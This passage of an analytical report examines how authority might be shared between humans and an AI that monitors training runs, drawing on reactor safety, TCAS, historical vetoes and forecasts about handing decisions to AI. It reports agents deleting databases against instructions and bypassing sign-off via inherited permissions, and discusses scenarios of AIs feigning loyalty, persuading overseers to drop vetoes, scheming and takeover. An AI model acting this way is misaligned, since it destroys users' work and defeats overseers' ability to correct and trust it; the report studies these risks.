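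These moves show that a developer can pull back within days when something alarms it, and they count against the idea that an AI's remit can only grow. But a pause does not necessarily change what agents may do once work resumes, so one has to compare their powers before and after it. Suppose a company adds 4 kinds of task to its agents' remit every month and removes 10 after an incident every six months. If the removals are permanent, the remit still grows by 14 kinds of task every half-year. If the company later restores all 10, it grows by 24. The remit would stay within bounds only if the company permanently removed as many kinds of task as it added.

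On the evidence so far, the agents' authority seems to be growing, with interruptions, rather than fluctuating around a fixed level. Automatic approval spread, Claude's share of research rose, and OpenAI restored the access it had withdrawn. However, the record covers only about a year, and a model may return with narrower permissions or closer monitoring. The September pause could still end that way.

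OpenAI could also pause comparatively easily. It alone owned the agents, so it could stop them without negotiating, and it mostly lost research time. If a council paused its monitor, clusters in two rival countries would go unwatched. Either government might then press for a restart before engineers had fixed the fault, or use the pause to train a forbidden model.

### Controls short of shutdown

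A council would have an easier choice if it could restrict the monitor without switching it off. Users of today's agents often lack such controls. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 documented incidents in which an interaction between people and an AI agent went wrong. In 81 of them, people could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent. This category includes cases where the user could only let the agent continue or disable it entirely. For example, when a Figma design tool kept reproducing Apple's weather app, the remedy was to disable the whole feature.

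The incidents come from public databases, so the counts depend on what journalists and others reported and can't be used to estimate how common each failure is. Individual cases are more informative, particularly about controls that failed in practice. Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database after he had told it to change nothing. Another agent kept deleting a Gmail inbox despite repeated commands to stop. A third wiped a production database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to object. Amazon's agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass a rule that two people must sign off on changes. An Amazon service in mainland China was down for roughly thirteen hours.

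Kiro's case is the closest to a growing remit, because the agent acquired authority that its overseers had given to someone else for another purpose. A monitoring AI could do the same, without any change to its written remit, if it used the account of an official allowed to order inspections or cut power.

Wang and colleagues find all 12 of their types of failure in agents with little autonomy and in agents with a lot, so having agents ask for approval more often is not a complete safeguard. They argue that users need controls between full delegation and doing everything by hand. For the monitoring AI, these might include pausing its powers in one country, limiting it to one suspension a day, or making it wait an hour before each suspension takes effect. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an opinion piece about military AI, likewise proposes levels of autonomy that commanders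 can adjust to the risk, with compulsory human checkpoints above certain thresholds.

Partial controls also improve the council's bargaining position, because they give it a better fallback than having no monitor. A council that can withdraw one power for a week is more likely to act than one that can only shut the monitor down.

### Reactor protection and the operators' override

Nuclear reactors divided authority between people and machines long before anyone worried about AI agents. Instruments track conditions such as temperature and pressure, and if these go outside set limits, the protection system inserts control rods that stop the chain reaction. Operators can also stop it by hand at any time, but they can't easily prevent an automatic shutdown. Emergency cooling also starts automatically, but at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, operators could turn it down once it was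 running.

On March 28, 1979, pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened. Within about eight seconds, the protection system shut the reactor down. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. About two minutes later, the falling pressure triggered the emergency pumps.

So far the machines had done their job. But a light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, whether or not it had closed, and another instrument made it look as if the system was filling with water. The operators had been trained to avoid overfilling, so within minutes they cut the flow of emergency cooling water. It took them more than two hours to block the leak, and about half of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired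 by the mathematician John Kemeny, concluded that it would have remained a fairly insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

The accident shows a danger of human override that people sometimes overlook when discussing AI. The conscientious people in charge stopped a machine that was acting correctly. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, so they had too much information as well as the wrong kind. A council could make the same mistake by cancelling a correct suspension because of a misleading report.

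Regulators responded by keeping the override but attaching conditions to it. In April 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told operators of similar reactors to keep the emergency pumps running until the plant met specific criteria, such as the coolant having stayed at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below its boiling point. It later required instruments that show the relief valve's actual position. German plants went further, with automatic systems that can handle the first 30 minutes of an accident without human action, which gives operators time to work out what is happening.

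In the cluster example, an equivalent rule would let the council cancel a suspension only after its own inspectors had confirmed certain facts about the run. This would make panicked or politically convenient cancellations less likely. But it would weaken the veto if only the AI could establish those facts, so the drafters would have to choose facts that human inspectors can check.

### Conflicting orders in the air

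Airliners carry a system called TCAS that warns pilots of a possible collision. Normally, air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. If two aircraft still get too close, their TCAS units exchange signals so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other gets an instruction to descend. The pilots then have perhaps half a minute before the aircraft meet.

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's automatic collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb, and the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

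The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed the same authority, whether the controller or TCAS, the automated collision-avoidance system. Under the controller's plan, the Tupolev would have descended and passed below a Boeing that stayed level. Under the TCAS instructions, it would have passed above a Boeing that descended. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both descended. German accident investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan in January 2001, when about 100 people were injured.

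In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, ruled that pilots must follow the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) even when a controller tells them otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilots report that they are responding to TCAS, the controller stops directing them until they report that the conflict is over. Authority passes to the machine for less than a minute and then returns to the controller without negotiation.

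The rule that gives TCAS priority has lasted, though pilots don't always obey it. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) examined how pilots near Boston responded when TCAS told them to climb. Only 13 percent responded as quickly and firmly as the system assumes, 63 percent went the right way but too slowly or gently, and 24 percent went the opposite way. Some of them could probably see the other aircraft and judged that they didn't need to climb. Even so, the pilots kept real authority in many of these encounters despite the rule. Some newer airliners now let the autopilot carry out the instruction.

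Suppose a monitoring AI orders a cluster in one country to stop while that country's government orders it to continue. Even if the council has decided that the AI's order prevails until the council rules otherwise, the cluster's operators may obey their government if that is what they have learned to do. The Überlingen collision suggests that everyone who might receive conflicting orders needs to know in advance whose to follow, and to practice following them.

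### A last-second recovery with a pilot override

The US Air Force began using the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to pass the last point at which it could avoid the ground, the system automatically rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot can override it, and it returns control once the danger is over.

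In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and his F-16 went into a supersonic dive. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The aircraft's automatic recovery system pulled it out of the dive as he was regaining consciousness. The system has saved more than ten pilots since its introduction.

The designers set three aims for the system, in order of priority: do no harm, stay out of the pilot's way, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions ranks below staying out of the way because a pilot who found the system a nuisance would switch it off, and then it would save nobody. The system therefore does not act until only about a second and a half remains, by which time an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. Pilots can fly low on purpose without triggering it.

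Because of this timing, the system rarely acts against the pilot's wishes. When it intervenes, the pilot is usually unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere. The override is for the rare case in which the system is wrong. Its long disuse is not a concern, because pilots exercise their authority throughout the rest of the flight. A council whose only task was to cancel suspensions would not get this practice.

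| System | What the machine may do | Who prevails in a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection | Stop the chain reaction and start emergency cooling | The machine on shutdown; operators on cooling, once the plant meets set conditions |
| TCAS | Tell pilots to climb or descend | TCAS over the controller; the pilot over TCAS if following it would be dangerous |
| Automatic ground-collision avoidance | Roll level and pull up | The pilot |

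The last column differs in each row, so no single rule about whether the person or the machine should win explains why these divisions have lasted. In each case, though, the machine's task is narrow and its abilities stay the same for years. People also know who has priority, at least since the rules changed after the two accidents, and false alarms are rare enough that people leave the system switched on.

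Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a protective system lacks some of these features. Its flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time, could act repeatedly, and did not appear in the pilots' manuals. False readings led to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, and it returned to service with software that compares two sensors and acts only once per event. MCAS had as narrow a task as the other three systems, so a narrow task is not enough by itself.

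### What a stabilizing AI would lack

Deciding when to suspend a training run is a much broader task than deciding when to shut down a reactor, even though the two orders look about equally narrow. A reactor can be shut down when its temperature passes a limit, whereas the monitor of a training run may have to judge what a developer is trying to build from incomplete and possibly falsified records. The developer, unlike the mountains on a terrain map, can also adapt to avoid detection. A laboratory that learns how the monitor recognizes forbidden runs can divide one into smaller pieces.

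The people involved may not want the machine to succeed either. Pilots want to avoid the ground, which is what their protective systems are designed to do. But a state on the council may want its own secret run to continue, so it could have a reason to disable the monitor, discredit it or cancel its suspensions even when they are correct.

Fixed capability would be the hardest feature to reproduce. After Überlingen, engineers revised TCAS so that it could better reverse its instructions when one crew did the opposite of them. European rules made the new version compulsory for existing airliners only at the end of 2015, more than thirteen years after the collision. Pilots and regulators had plenty of time to learn what each version did. Anthropic's index, by comparison, rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months.

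Priority rules depend on this slowness. TCAS overrides the controller because, in the last half-minute, it has fresher information and can coordinate both aircraft. If its skill relative to the controller's changed every few months, a rule that was right for one version could be wrong for the next. A council would face this problem each time it replaced the monitor. It could keep the same monitor, but the supervised models would keep improving unless the agreement also stopped their development.

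When the events a monitor looks for are rare, most of its alarms can be false even if its error rate is low. Suppose developers start 1,000 large training runs a year, 2 of which are forbidden. A monitor that catches both but wrongly suspends 1 percent of the rest will make about 12 suspensions, 10 of them mistaken. The council would soon get used to cancelling suspensions. To make only one mistaken suspension every ten years, the monitor could wrongly suspend no more than one permitted run in 10,000.

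Reactor designers reduce false alarms by using several sensors and having the system act only if at least two signal an emergency. If each of four independent sensors gives a false alarm 1 percent of the time, at least one will do so in about 4 percent of cases, but two or more will do so in only about 0.06 percent. This hardly reduces protection. If each sensor misses a real emergency 1 percent of the time, the system fails to act only when at least three of the four miss it, which happens about four times in a million. Four copies of the same AI wouldn't give this benefit, because they would tend to make the same mistake about the same run. The council would need monitors built by different teams and based on different evidence, such as electricity use, chip records and inspectors' visits.

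The easiest feature for drafters to copy is a clear priority rule. They could also copy how TCAS and the fighter's recovery system give control back. In the cluster example, a suspension stands unless the council cancels it within 72 hours. If it instead expired after 72 hours unless the council confirmed it, the AI could never keep a run suspended just because nobody was paying attention. But an inattentive council would then let forbidden runs resume instead of leaving harmless ones suspended, so the better default depends on which mistake would do more damage.

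## How vetoes between human institutions have fared

Unlike reactor protection and collision-avoidance systems, kings, presidents and legislators have their own goals and may try to get around those who can overrule them. Vetoes between them have had very different outcomes. The British royal veto fell out of use, and the Polish liberum veto nearly paralyzed the national parliament. The American presidential veto is still in use after more than two centuries.

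### The British royal veto

After both houses of the British Parliament pass a bill, it becomes law only if the monarch assents. William III refused several bills in the 1690s. The last refusal came on March 11, 1708, when Queen Anne blocked a bill to organize a militia in Scotland. Her ministers advised her to refuse because a French fleet was on its way to Scotland to support a rival claimant to her throne, and they feared that the militia would be disloyal. Her veto is therefore weak evidence that the monarch was making her own decisions.

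The veto might have gone unused since then because ministers avoided bills that the monarch would reject, or because the monarch could no longer safely reject any bill. We can distinguish these explanations by looking at occasions when the monarch and the ministers clearly disagreed.

For a century after 1708, the monarch could still prevail over ministers. In 1801 the prime minister, William Pitt, wanted to let Catholics sit in Parliament. George III made clear he would never agree, and Pitt resigned. In 1807 another government dropped a bill to open senior army posts to Catholics, then lost office because it wouldn't promise the king to leave the subject alone. The king got his way both times without using the veto. But his power to choose ministers probably mattered more than the veto, so these episodes are evidence of royal influence in general.

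Later monarchs lost similar disputes. George IV also opposed letting Catholics into Parliament, but gave in in 1829 because he couldn't find other ministers able to govern. William IV dismissed his government in 1834 and had to take it back within months, after an election failed to give its replacement a majority. George V considered refusing a bill for Irish self-government, which he feared would lead to civil war, but signed it in 1914. Anticipation therefore explains part of the veto's early disuse, but it later went unused because monarchs had lost real authority.

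Monarchs lost the practical power to veto bills largely because they needed Parliament to approve taxes. Scotland's separate parliament had already put this pressure on Queen Anne. In 1703 she refused its bill on the succession to the throne, it withheld money, and she assented the next year. By the late nineteenth century, a monarch who vetoed a major government bill would probably have lost the ministers behind it and found no others who could pass a budget. Nobody had abolished the veto, but a monarch stood to lose more by using it than by accepting almost any bill.

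In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of constitutional monarchy, a patient elite that foresaw the eventual loss of its authority would have refused the first concession. British monarchs lost their authority so slowly that none of them had to decide whether to give up all of it.

### The Polish liberum veto

In the Sejm, the parliament of Poland–Lithuania, a single deputy could end the session and void everything it had agreed. Deputies represented local assemblies of nobles. The nobles considered one another equals, so they believed a majority had no right to overrule even one district.

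The rule had a sensible purpose. *Polish Seym in the Light of Recent Research* (Czapliński, 1970) points out that the king, who had estates and offices to give away, could usually buy a majority but hardly everyone. *Liberum veto* (ldkistorija.lt) adds that until the mid-seventeenth century an objection could make the majority reconsider and take account of the provinces. *The unanimity rule and religious fractionalisation in the Polish-Lithuanian Republic* (Roháč, 2008) credits the rule with securing religious freedom and domestic peace in a divided country while other Europeans fought over religion.

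At first, the unanimity rule did little damage. Czapliński counts 69 Sejms between 1572 and 1652, only 11 of which ended without passing laws. In theory, all the laws of one session passed or failed together, but the deputies usually dropped a contested bill and went on to the next. A diary of the Sejm of 1611 describes deputies crossing out and tearing up the bills that met with objections and keeping the other 140. Sometimes they passed a measure even though a few deputies disagreed.

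This restraint didn't last. In 1652 one deputy refused to let the Sejm continue past its time limit, and the others accepted that he could. In 1669 a deputy broke up a Sejm before it had finished its work, and the Sejm of 1688 collapsed before it had elected a speaker. Under Augustus II, who reigned for most of the years from 1697 to 1733, only 8 of 18 Sejms passed any laws. During the next thirty years, only one did.

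Between 1573 and 1763, 53 of about 150 Sejms passed nothing, and the liberum veto caused 32 of those failures. If Czapliński's count is comparable, about 42 of the 53 failures came after 1652, when roughly half of all Sejms failed.

Foreign governments discovered that they needed to bribe only one deputy to disrupt a Sejm. Historians attribute 11 of the 28 disruptions between 1697 and 1763 to Russia, and 7 each to Prussia and France. Zielińska, in *Jak liberum veto „wygórowało” w Rzeczypospolitej*, describes Russia, with Prussia's help, as the veto's caring guardian, because failed Sejms prevented reforms.

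Local assemblies took over much of the work of government, which mostly benefited the great landowners who dominated them. Nobles also held "confederated" Sejms, special sessions in which the liberum veto did not apply. Reforms between 1764 and 1766 introduced majority voting on most economic and tax matters, but conservatives and foreign powers defended the veto on the rest. A confederated Sejm finally abolished it in the constitution of May 3, 1791. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 Poland's neighbors had divided up the whole country. They might have done so even without the veto, but a century of failed Sejms had made it much harder to raise taxes and pay for an army.

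The Polish case suggests that a council should not let each member use its veto alone. If any one delegate can cancel the AI's suspensions, a developer with a forbidden training run needs only one friendly delegate to lift a suspension. The early Sejms suggest a limited remedy, which is to let an objection block the disputed item without ending the meeting or voiding everything else.

### The American presidential veto

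An American president can veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. Cameron's *The Presidential Veto* reports that presidents vetoed about 2 percent of the bills Congress passed between 1945 and 1992, but as many as 20 percent of very important bills when their opponents controlled Congress.

The average is low partly because most bills are minor. In June 1947 Harry Truman vetoed a bill to help the guardian of a single child. That same month he vetoed the Taft–Hartley Act, one of the most important American labor laws of the century, though Congress overrode him. A council that cancelled only 2 percent of suspensions might likewise have cancelled a large share of the important ones.

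Presidents also threaten vetoes, which provides direct evidence that the power changes bills. Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, studied 443 bills from the same period, 106 of which had drawn a threat. They compared what the president had objected to with what Congress finally sent him:

| Response to the threat | President signed | President vetoed |
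|---|---|---|
| No concession | 0 | 33 |
| Some concessions | 27 | 36 |
| All objections met | 10 | 0 |

Congress made concessions on 73 of the 106 bills, or 69 percent. This figure understates how well threats worked, because the study included every veto of a non-minor bill but only a sample of the bills that presidents signed. Corrected for this, the share of threatened bills that Congress left unchanged was only about one in ten. Presidents signed more than half of threatened bills after getting only part of what they wanted, so a threat was usually a way to start bargaining and not a binding commitment.

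These figures don't show what Congress would have done without a veto threat, and they leave out bills that died after one. But evidence from actual vetoes points the same way. *Cameron*, adambrown.info's summary of Cameron's book on veto bargaining, reports that when Congress passed a vetoed bill again, it made concessions in 80 percent of cases.

Presidents have come to rely more on veto threats. *Veto Threat Bargaining with a Bicameral Congress* reports that they routinely threatened vetoes between 1985 and 2016, even as actual vetoes dropped sharply. The drop is therefore poor evidence that the veto has fallen out of use, though some controversial bills may never reach the president. In 2007 and 2008, for example, Republican senators used delaying tactics to block many bills that George W. Bush would presumably have vetoed.

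Congress may also avoid vetoes without waiting for a threat, as the agenda-setter model predicts. Cameron thinks this effect could be large but is very hard to measure, since no president has ever lacked the veto.

A president can also use the veto to protect something he has already done. In 2008 Congress passed a bill to ban waterboarding, an interrogation method the CIA had used under Bush. Bush vetoed the bill and Congress failed to override him, so a majority in both houses could not end a practice it had never approved. The same could happen if the council needed unanimity to correct the monitoring AI. If the AI started to interpret "suspending a run" as including shutting down a whole cluster, one delegate whose country benefited could block all the others from correcting it.

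### Does adding veto holders block change?

In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argues that policy becomes harder to change as more actors have to consent and as their preferences move further apart. Adding a veto holder makes no difference if its preferences lie between those of the existing ones.

In the earlier example of remits on a line, where the fallback is 0, an AI whose ideal is 10 and a council whose ideal is 4 both prefer any remit between 0 and 8 to the fallback. If a second council has a veto and an ideal of 2, it will reject anything above 4, which halves the range of possible agreements. If the second council's ideal is 6, it will accept anything up to 12, so its veto leaves the range unchanged.

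The Polish case fits Tsebelis's theory only if one considers more than the formal rules. Any deputy could insist on unanimity both before and after 1652, yet the share of Sejms that failed rose from 16 percent to about half. The theory can explain part of the rise through bribes, which effectively gave a veto to foreign governments that wanted no reform. But earlier Sejms had also succeeded because deputies agreed to drop disputed bills one at a time, a custom that a count of veto holders leaves out.

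A British monarch who always follows the ministers' advice has, in effect, the same preferences as the ministers. The theory correctly implies that the monarch's veto no longer makes policy harder to change, but it doesn't explain why monarchs began to follow ministers' advice.

The United States offers a better test, because the number of veto holders stays the same while the distance between them varies. Cameron reports that, in one well-known study, the number of very important laws differed little whether one party controlled both Congress and the presidency or control was divided. A later study by Howell and colleagues found about 28 percent fewer important laws when control became divided. This drop supports Tsebelis's prediction, but the effect is moderate. Parties that disagree strongly can still find bills that both prefer to the existing law.

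### What keeps a veto in working order

A veto holder needs information that doesn't come from the party it is supposed to check. US presidents have their own advisers and departments to study bills from Congress, so they can object to particular provisions. British monarchs came to depend on the advice of the ministers whose bills they were supposed to judge. A council that relied on the monitoring AI's files would be in a similar position to those monarchs, even if its members were free to disagree.

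A veto holder must also be able to tolerate what follows a refusal. When a president vetoes an ordinary bill, the old law usually continues. Vetoing a spending bill is more serious because parts of the government may have to close, as they did after Bill Clinton rejected Republican budget measures in 1995. A British monarch who refused a bill could be left without a workable government.

A fallback can also be too comfortable. Polish landowners ran their districts well without a functioning Sejm, and Russia gained from its paralysis. In the council's case, cancelling one suspension should be bearable, but no delegate should profit from stopping the whole system.

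A veto also needs defenders when the other side tries to ignore or abolish it. A US president has voters who want certain bills stopped, and needs only slightly more than a third of one house to prevent an override. This was enough even for Gerald Ford, who used the veto heavily although he had never been elected president and faced large opposition majorities after 1974. A British monarch in 1914 would have had far less support in a fight with elected ministers. But support alone doesn't make a veto beneficial, since the liberum veto had determined defenders at home and abroad.

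A veto holder must be able to withstand the political damage from using the veto. Cameron describes research showing that major vetoes under divided government reduce a president's popularity. Congress sometimes passes a popular bill just before an election to provoke a veto. A president can withstand that loss of popularity because Congress can't normally remove him over a policy dispute. Council delegates would likewise need some protection from being recalled the first time they cancelled a suspension their government supported.

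A veto shouldn't be too easy to use either. A bribed Polish deputy could gain by wrecking a session while everyone else bore the loss. The American override rule limits this danger, because a president can't block a bill that has overwhelming support in Congress. An override for the council could let most delegates overrule a single member, but it would weaken the protection of a state that was right to object.

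These conditions are a plausible reading of three cases picked for their contrasts. They haven't been tested, and studying other vetoes might lead to different ones.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

In all three cases, the two sides had similar abilities. If Congress wrote a bill too complicated for a president to follow, he could hire people as capable as those who wrote it. Deputies, kings and ministers could understand one another's arguments, even when they had different information. A council might not be able to hire anyone who understood the monitoring AI's reasoning, and a second AI that understood it might be just as hard to check.

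Power also shifted slowly. More than 120 years passed between Anne's veto and George IV giving in on allowing Catholics to sit in Parliament. The Poles had 139 years between the veto's first disruption in 1652 and the constitution that abolished it, and their reform still came too late. The relative power of a council and its monitor could change as much in a few model upgrades, before the council had learned from its first mistakes.

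Humans can, however, retrain an AI or test a copy of it, which Pitt could not do with George III.

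## Forecasts and arguments about partial handoff to AI

Most people who write about handing decisions to AI expect humans to share authority with it only temporarily. They disagree about what will end this arrangement and whether anyone should try to prolong it.

### Trust too early, decisions too late

Kokotajlo guesses that leaders will hand off trust to AIs too early and decisions too late. That mix of authority would be what he calls the "worst of both worlds", because people would bear most of the risk of a handoff and miss many of its benefits. In *Types of Handoff to AIs*, he imagines superhuman AIs that control their own datacenters and may improve themselves, so they could take over the world if they tried, while humans insist on making decisions that the AIs would make better and faster.

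One premise is that companies and governments will accept very large risks. For example, they might let AIs automate AI research even when they can't rule out that the AIs are secretly working against them. Recent events give this premise some support. Claude's share of Anthropic's research rose quickly in 2026, even as models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked targets outside their remit. But nobody has shown that these models could take over, so their use isn't yet an example of the large handoff the argument is about.

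Kokotajlo also assumes that people will keep a human in the loop long after that person has stopped helping. The evidence for this is mixed. Users of Claude Code approve nearly every command but reject 39 percent of plans, so people may give up tedious decisions early and keep prominent ones. He considers a decision handed off if the human merely rubber-stamps it, so the delay he fears would come only from overseers who actually stop or slow the AI.

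Such a delay might even be worthwhile. Kokotajlo says he isn't confident in this forecast, since even honest and obedient AIs might not share people's goals. Overseers would find it hard to tell whether an AI's decisions were better by human standards without checking them for a while.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the AIs' rules tell them to obey the Oversight Committee, but the committee stops using its veto after the AIs talk its members out of every objection. The members are right to stop objecting if the AIs were correct every time, but AIs that were merely very persuasive would also have won every argument. Someone could test for this by having the AIs argue to the members for several treaties, including one that outside experts knew to be bad. If the members accepted that one too, their earlier agreement would be little evidence that the AIs had been right.

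Obedience can be just as misleading. In the scenario's other ending, humans can no longer stop the AIs after about September 2027. But for at least several months, executives and politicians keep arguing and giving orders, and the AIs pretend to be loyal and obey. An observer who looked only at obedience would conclude that humans were still in charge.

A commenter under the post suggests that there may also be an "epistemic handoff". A president might make every decision himself but base each one on an AI's briefings. He would be in much the same position as the British monarchs who depended on their ministers for advice about the ministers' own bills.

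### Deferring by degrees

Greenblatt and Stastny, in their Redwood Research post, describe a range of ways to use AI. At one end, developers assume the AI may be scheming (secretly working against them) and rely on safeguards that would hold even if it were. At the other end, developers let AIs do nearly all the work of managing AI risk, including building successors and choosing a strategy, and would be in serious trouble if the AIs turned out to want power for themselves.

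Under partial deference, developers might keep safeguards that would stop only some kinds of misbehavior, defer to the AI where its work is hard to check, and leave other areas to humans. Greenblatt and Stastny expect deference on selected tasks to become important well before full deference does.

Before deferring fully to an AI, they require that it not be scheming, that it be wise, and that it really try to do good work even when nobody can check the answer. In a comment under Kokotajlo's post, one of the two writes that the last two requirements may be harder to meet than keeping AIs from seeking power for themselves. For example, if training methods change and the council asks its monitor how to revise the agreement, an AI with no interest in power could still give a mediocre answer without anyone noticing.

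Even after full deference, they want the AIs to remain corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction from some group of humans or a human-run institution. Humans would keep formal authority to intervene but wouldn't expect to use it often. In day-to-day management of AI risk, this authority comes close to a veto that is idle by design. The veto protects people only if later AIs also remain corrigible.

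Greenblatt and Stastny don't try to make partial deference last. If the first AIs were good at everything except strategy, humans could choose the strategy until a later AI could be trusted with it. But Greenblatt and Stastny expect human work to quickly become uncompetitive. An AI only as clever as the best human experts might run more than 30 times faster than a person, so it would lose the equivalent of 90 days' work during a 72-hour review by the council.

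They hope that trustworthy AIs will make their successors more trustworthy, which they call a "Basin of Good Deference". The first AI wouldn't have to be perfect, but it would have to be good enough for its successors to improve. In an invented example, an AI with fewer than 10 serious flaws builds a successor with two fewer, while an AI with more than 10 misses so many problems that its successor has two more. The fourth successor then has no flaws if the first AI had 8, but 20 if the first AI had 12.

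They are fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but less sure how hard it is to reach. They tentatively put the chance that AIs with a good start would manage the risks at over 90 percent, even with a lead of only about a month over other dangers, such as a rival's AI. No experiment supports that number. Results from recent model upgrades are mixed. Mythos 5.1 overreached less often than Mythos 5 in Anthropic's exercise, but GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests. Humans still directed the development of all these models, so the results are little evidence of what AIs would do if they directed it.

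If there is no such basin, Greenblatt and Stastny think humans could defer only on tasks other than making deference safer, and would have to aim for a different end state. Partial deference might then last longer, because humans couldn't safely let AIs choose their successors. Greenblatt and Stastny would strongly prefer more time before deferring at all, and recommend rushing into full deference only if nobody can get that time.

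### Losing influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose their influence even if no AI ever sought power. People influence governments and markets deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because governments and companies need their work. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to keep its people educated and represented than one that lives on workers' taxes.

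Competition drives the handoff. As AI becomes better and cheaper than human labor, companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to do, which makes them easier to replace. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder for people to defend it in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money lobbying against laws that protect jobs.

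Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of human disempowerment. If it is relative, people stay wealthy but control a shrinking share of economic activity. If it is absolute, they can't afford basic necessities, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy.

On this view, the council in the cluster example could follow all its rules and still lose its independence. Its delegates represent governments that might come to rely on AI for most of their revenue. A delegate might then refuse to cancel any suspension that her government's AI advisers supported. In Mohseni's bargaining model, human leverage also comes from the AI's need for people.

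One reason to doubt the argument, which Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, is that workers have received around 60 percent of American national income for more than a century, despite waves of automation. They answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly every kind of thinking. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the argument a forecast about future systems. The delays caused by human reviewers at Anthropic are evidence that the competitive pressure exists, but not that governments will neglect citizens they no longer need.

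#### Would owners vote to keep their power?

Critics of this argument say self-interest would keep people from losing control to AIs. Shareholders, directors and politicians want to keep their power, so they will reject any arrangement that takes it from them, and they don't need to coordinate to do this. Technological change may move wealth between owners, but the critics see no reason it would move control from people to AIs that do what their owners want.

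Defenders reply with an example of two competing groups of humans and AIs. The humans in group A tell their AI to make the group as powerful as possible. Those in group B say the same, but add that humans must stay in charge. If the extra condition makes B any less effective at gaining power, A gets ahead, and the group that wins has no humans in charge.

The critics answer that B could let its AI compete exactly as A's does and keep only the final say over how to use the gains. If the AI were reliably aligned, this would put B at almost no disadvantage. If B first had to make its AI reliable, B could lose the race because of the delay, but the critics would blame that on misaligned AI rather than a gradual loss of influence.

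The dispute then depends on whether safety work sets B back once or continually. If B loses 10 percent of its resources once and then grows as fast as A, it remains at 90 percent of A's size. If safety work makes B fall behind by 2 percent every month, it will be at about 30 percent of A's size after five years. The defenders expect a continuing setback, because high-quality checks on each new AI will keep requiring substantial resources and rivals can skip them. Greenblatt and Stastny call this extra work a tax. They expect it to become small eventually, but think it could first require more work than making AIs more capable.

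The critics' case is also stronger for formal authority than for real authority. Owners have to notice that they are losing control before they can vote to keep it, and executives already dominate the boards of many companies whose shareholders hold all the votes. The critics accept some of this, and don't mind if AIs make the decisions, provided that people ultimately choose how to spend the profits.

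Even if the critics are right, most people may not benefit. The owners could keep control while everyone else lost their jobs and influence. The critics concede that this is possible, and claim only that some humans would stay in power and could cheaply support the rest.

### Dividing territory instead of sharing decisions

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a personal guest post for the research organization Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) suggests dividing the universe between humans and AIs. Humans would keep complete control of the solar system and a large share of other resources, and AIs would decide what to do with the rest. Most people care far more about what happens near Earth than about distant galaxies, so both sides might get most of what they want.

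The proposal follows from a low opinion of vetoes. Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a much wiser AI to letting an amateur veto chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. The experiments on human–AI teams partly support the comparison, since adding a human to a more accurate AI usually made the results worse. But Carlsen and the amateur both want to win. If an AI wants something different from the council, a veto may benefit the council, as it does in the agenda-setter model, even though the council understands less than the AI.

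Dividing authority by territory would avoid several problems with a veto. Nobody would have to wait for approval, and no council would have to judge work it couldn't understand. This arrangement resembles the proposal to assign most X-rays to either a radiologist or an AI instead of having one check the other.

The border would still need protection. AIs with most of the universe's resources would gain little by taking the solar system, but they could do it easily. In Fearon's models, a division lasts only while neither side would rather fight than live with it, and humans could do very little to deter an attack. Humans would depend on the AIs' goodwill, so it makes sense that Bentham's Bulldog lists strong evidence of alignment first among the conditions for a handoff.

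Each side might also object to what happened in the other's territory. Bentham's Bulldog admits that people might be horrified if the AIs filled space with enormous numbers of beings whose lives were barely worth living. The AIs might be just as appalled by how humans treated animals or digital minds in the solar system. Bentham's Bulldog accepts the risk of serious moral errors near Earth for the sake of the compromise.

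The division also doesn't settle who should have stabilizing powers on Earth. A forbidden training run or an engineered pandemic would start inside human territory. If humans wanted an AI to stop either one, they would have to decide what that AI could do without permission, and they would again face the problem of mixed authority.

The handoff would also be gradual. The AIs would first have to succeed at lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then advise humans on important decisions for a while. Before giving up power, governments might also require leading AIs from different companies to agree on a plan. If the handoff came early, Bentham's Bulldog would want a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, through which humans could take back control.

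### Handing decisions back

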